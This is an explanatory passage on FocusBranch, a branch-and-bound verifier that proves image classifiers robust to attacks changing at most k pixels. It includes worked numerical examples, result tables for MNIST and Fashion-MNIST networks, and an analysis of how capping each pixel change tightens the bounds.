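Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, present a verifier for attacks that change at most k pixels. It uses *branch and bound*, which means computing a bound for a whole set of cases and splitting the set only if the bound is inconclusive:

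1. The program encloses each nonlinear step of the network between two straight lines. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin.
2. It computes how far each pixel could lower that function at worst, and subtracts the k largest reductions.
3. If the result is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program splits the permitted perturbations into overlapping groups and bounds each group separately.
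4. When a group has shrunk to a single set of k pixels and its bound is still inconclusive, an exact solver either finds a successful attack on those pixels or proves that none exists.

For example, suppose an image has four pixels, k = 2, and the linear function equals 5 at the original image. Changing pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4 can lower it by at most 3, 2.5, 1 and 0.5, respectively. The first bound is 5 − (3 + 2.5) = −0.5, which is inconclusive. For perturbations that change pixel 3 and at most one other pixel, the bound is 5 − (1 + 3) = 1, so no successful attack changes pixel 3. The same calculation for pixel 4 gives 1.5, which rules it out too. Of the six possible pairs, only pixels 1 and 2 remain. With pixels 3 and 4 fixed, the values inside the network vary less, so the program can draw tighter lines and compute a better bound for that pair.

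The program can also bound a whole block of pixels at once. For example, a block containing pixels 1, 3 and 4 covers three pairs. Larger blocks cover more cases but have looser bounds, so FocusBranch first tests a sample of blocks, estimates how often each kind succeeds and how long it takes, and uses these estimates to plan the splitting.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, nearly all for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures of the same size. For those two datasets, they first ran the attack σ-zero and set aside the images it could fool. The proofs then give a lower limit on robust accuracy and the attack gives an upper one. Here are two of the networks, with 100 images each:

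| Pixel budget k | MNIST, 512 neurons: proven robust | No attack known | Fashion-MNIST, 4,504 neurons: proven robust | No attack known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 68 | 68 |
| 4 | 70 | 72 | 54 | 60 |
| 5 | 52 | 57 | 32 | 54 |
| 6 | 29 | 46 | 4 | 47 |

At k = 3, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the robust accuracy on these images is known exactly. At k = 6, the second network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 47%.

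Across the 11 networks tested at k = 5, FocusBranch proved robustness for 641 of the 740 images without a known attack, while Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's convex hull verifier proved it for 375. On convolutional networks, much of the improvement comes from processing many groups in parallel, which the older verifier can't do.

The tests are still small, and none comes close to an ImageNet network or a budget of hundreds of pixels. Each proof had a limit of 30 minutes, or an hour for the largest network, on a server with four high-end GPUs. Deng and colleagues tried only k = 3 and ten images for each of two networks, the largest one, which has 34,688 neurons, and the single CIFAR-10 network. FocusBranch verified four of the five remaining CIFAR-10 images.

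Other methods obtain proofs for larger networks by classifying many copies of an image, each with a different set of pixels removed, and taking a majority vote. A few changed pixels can influence only some of the votes. Deng and colleagues note that classifying so many copies makes every prediction much slower.

### What a magnitude cap does to the bound

FocusBranch as published does not cap the size of each change. In the paper, ε stands for the number of changed pixels, and the main tests let each of those pixels take any value in the image range. However, the method could accept a cap with little change. Its formula for the worst effect of a pixel uses a lower and an upper limit for every entry, and the proof of the formula requires only that the original value lies between them. As with PGD0, replacing the image range with the part of it that the cap allows would limit both the number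 of changed pixels and the size of each change.

A proof that an image is robust to pixel changes of any size still holds when the size of each change is capped, because a cap only removes perturbations. The 52 MNIST images proven robust to five changed pixels are therefore also robust to five changes of at most 0.1 each. A cap should also allow proofs for images that FocusBranch can't currently verify.

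A single linear layer shows why, because the best joint attack, as in the earlier linear model, lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. Halving the cap ε therefore halves the worst-case loss of margin. In the eight-entry example, the original margin is 3.9. With k = 3 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 3.9 − 4.8 = −0.9, and an attack exists. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 3.9 − 2.4 = 1.5, which proves that no attack exists. The loss can deviate slightly from this proportionality because an entry close to 0 or 1 may not be able to change by the full cap without leaving the image range.

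In a deeper network, a smaller cap also makes the bound more accurate. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If a neuron's input could be either negative or positive, the straight lines in step 1 can't match the bend at zero exactly, and the gap makes the bound more pessimistic. If the input can't change sign, the function is a straight line over the whole range, so there is no gap.

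Suppose a neuron's input is 0.3 and its k largest weights add up to 5:

| Magnitude cap | Range of the input | Largest gap between the upper line and the function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.7 to 1.3 | 0.455 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0 |

Halving the cap from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the gap by almost two thirds, and halving it again, to 0.05, removes the gap. The next layer then starts from narrower ranges. A smaller cap therefore makes verification easier as well as making the attacker's search harder, as long as k stays the same.

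Attacks with a tight cap on the size of each change need a much larger k, though, often hundreds or thousands of entries. In the linear layer, the bound never gets worse when an attack can change ten times as many entries by a tenth as much. But if the first bound on a real network is inconclusive, the program has far more sets of pixels to split than at k = 5.

When the cap on each change is very small, verification may not need to account for the pixel budget. In the eight-entry example, changing every entry by 0.05 lowers the margin by only 2.0, so a single calculation proves the image robust for every k.
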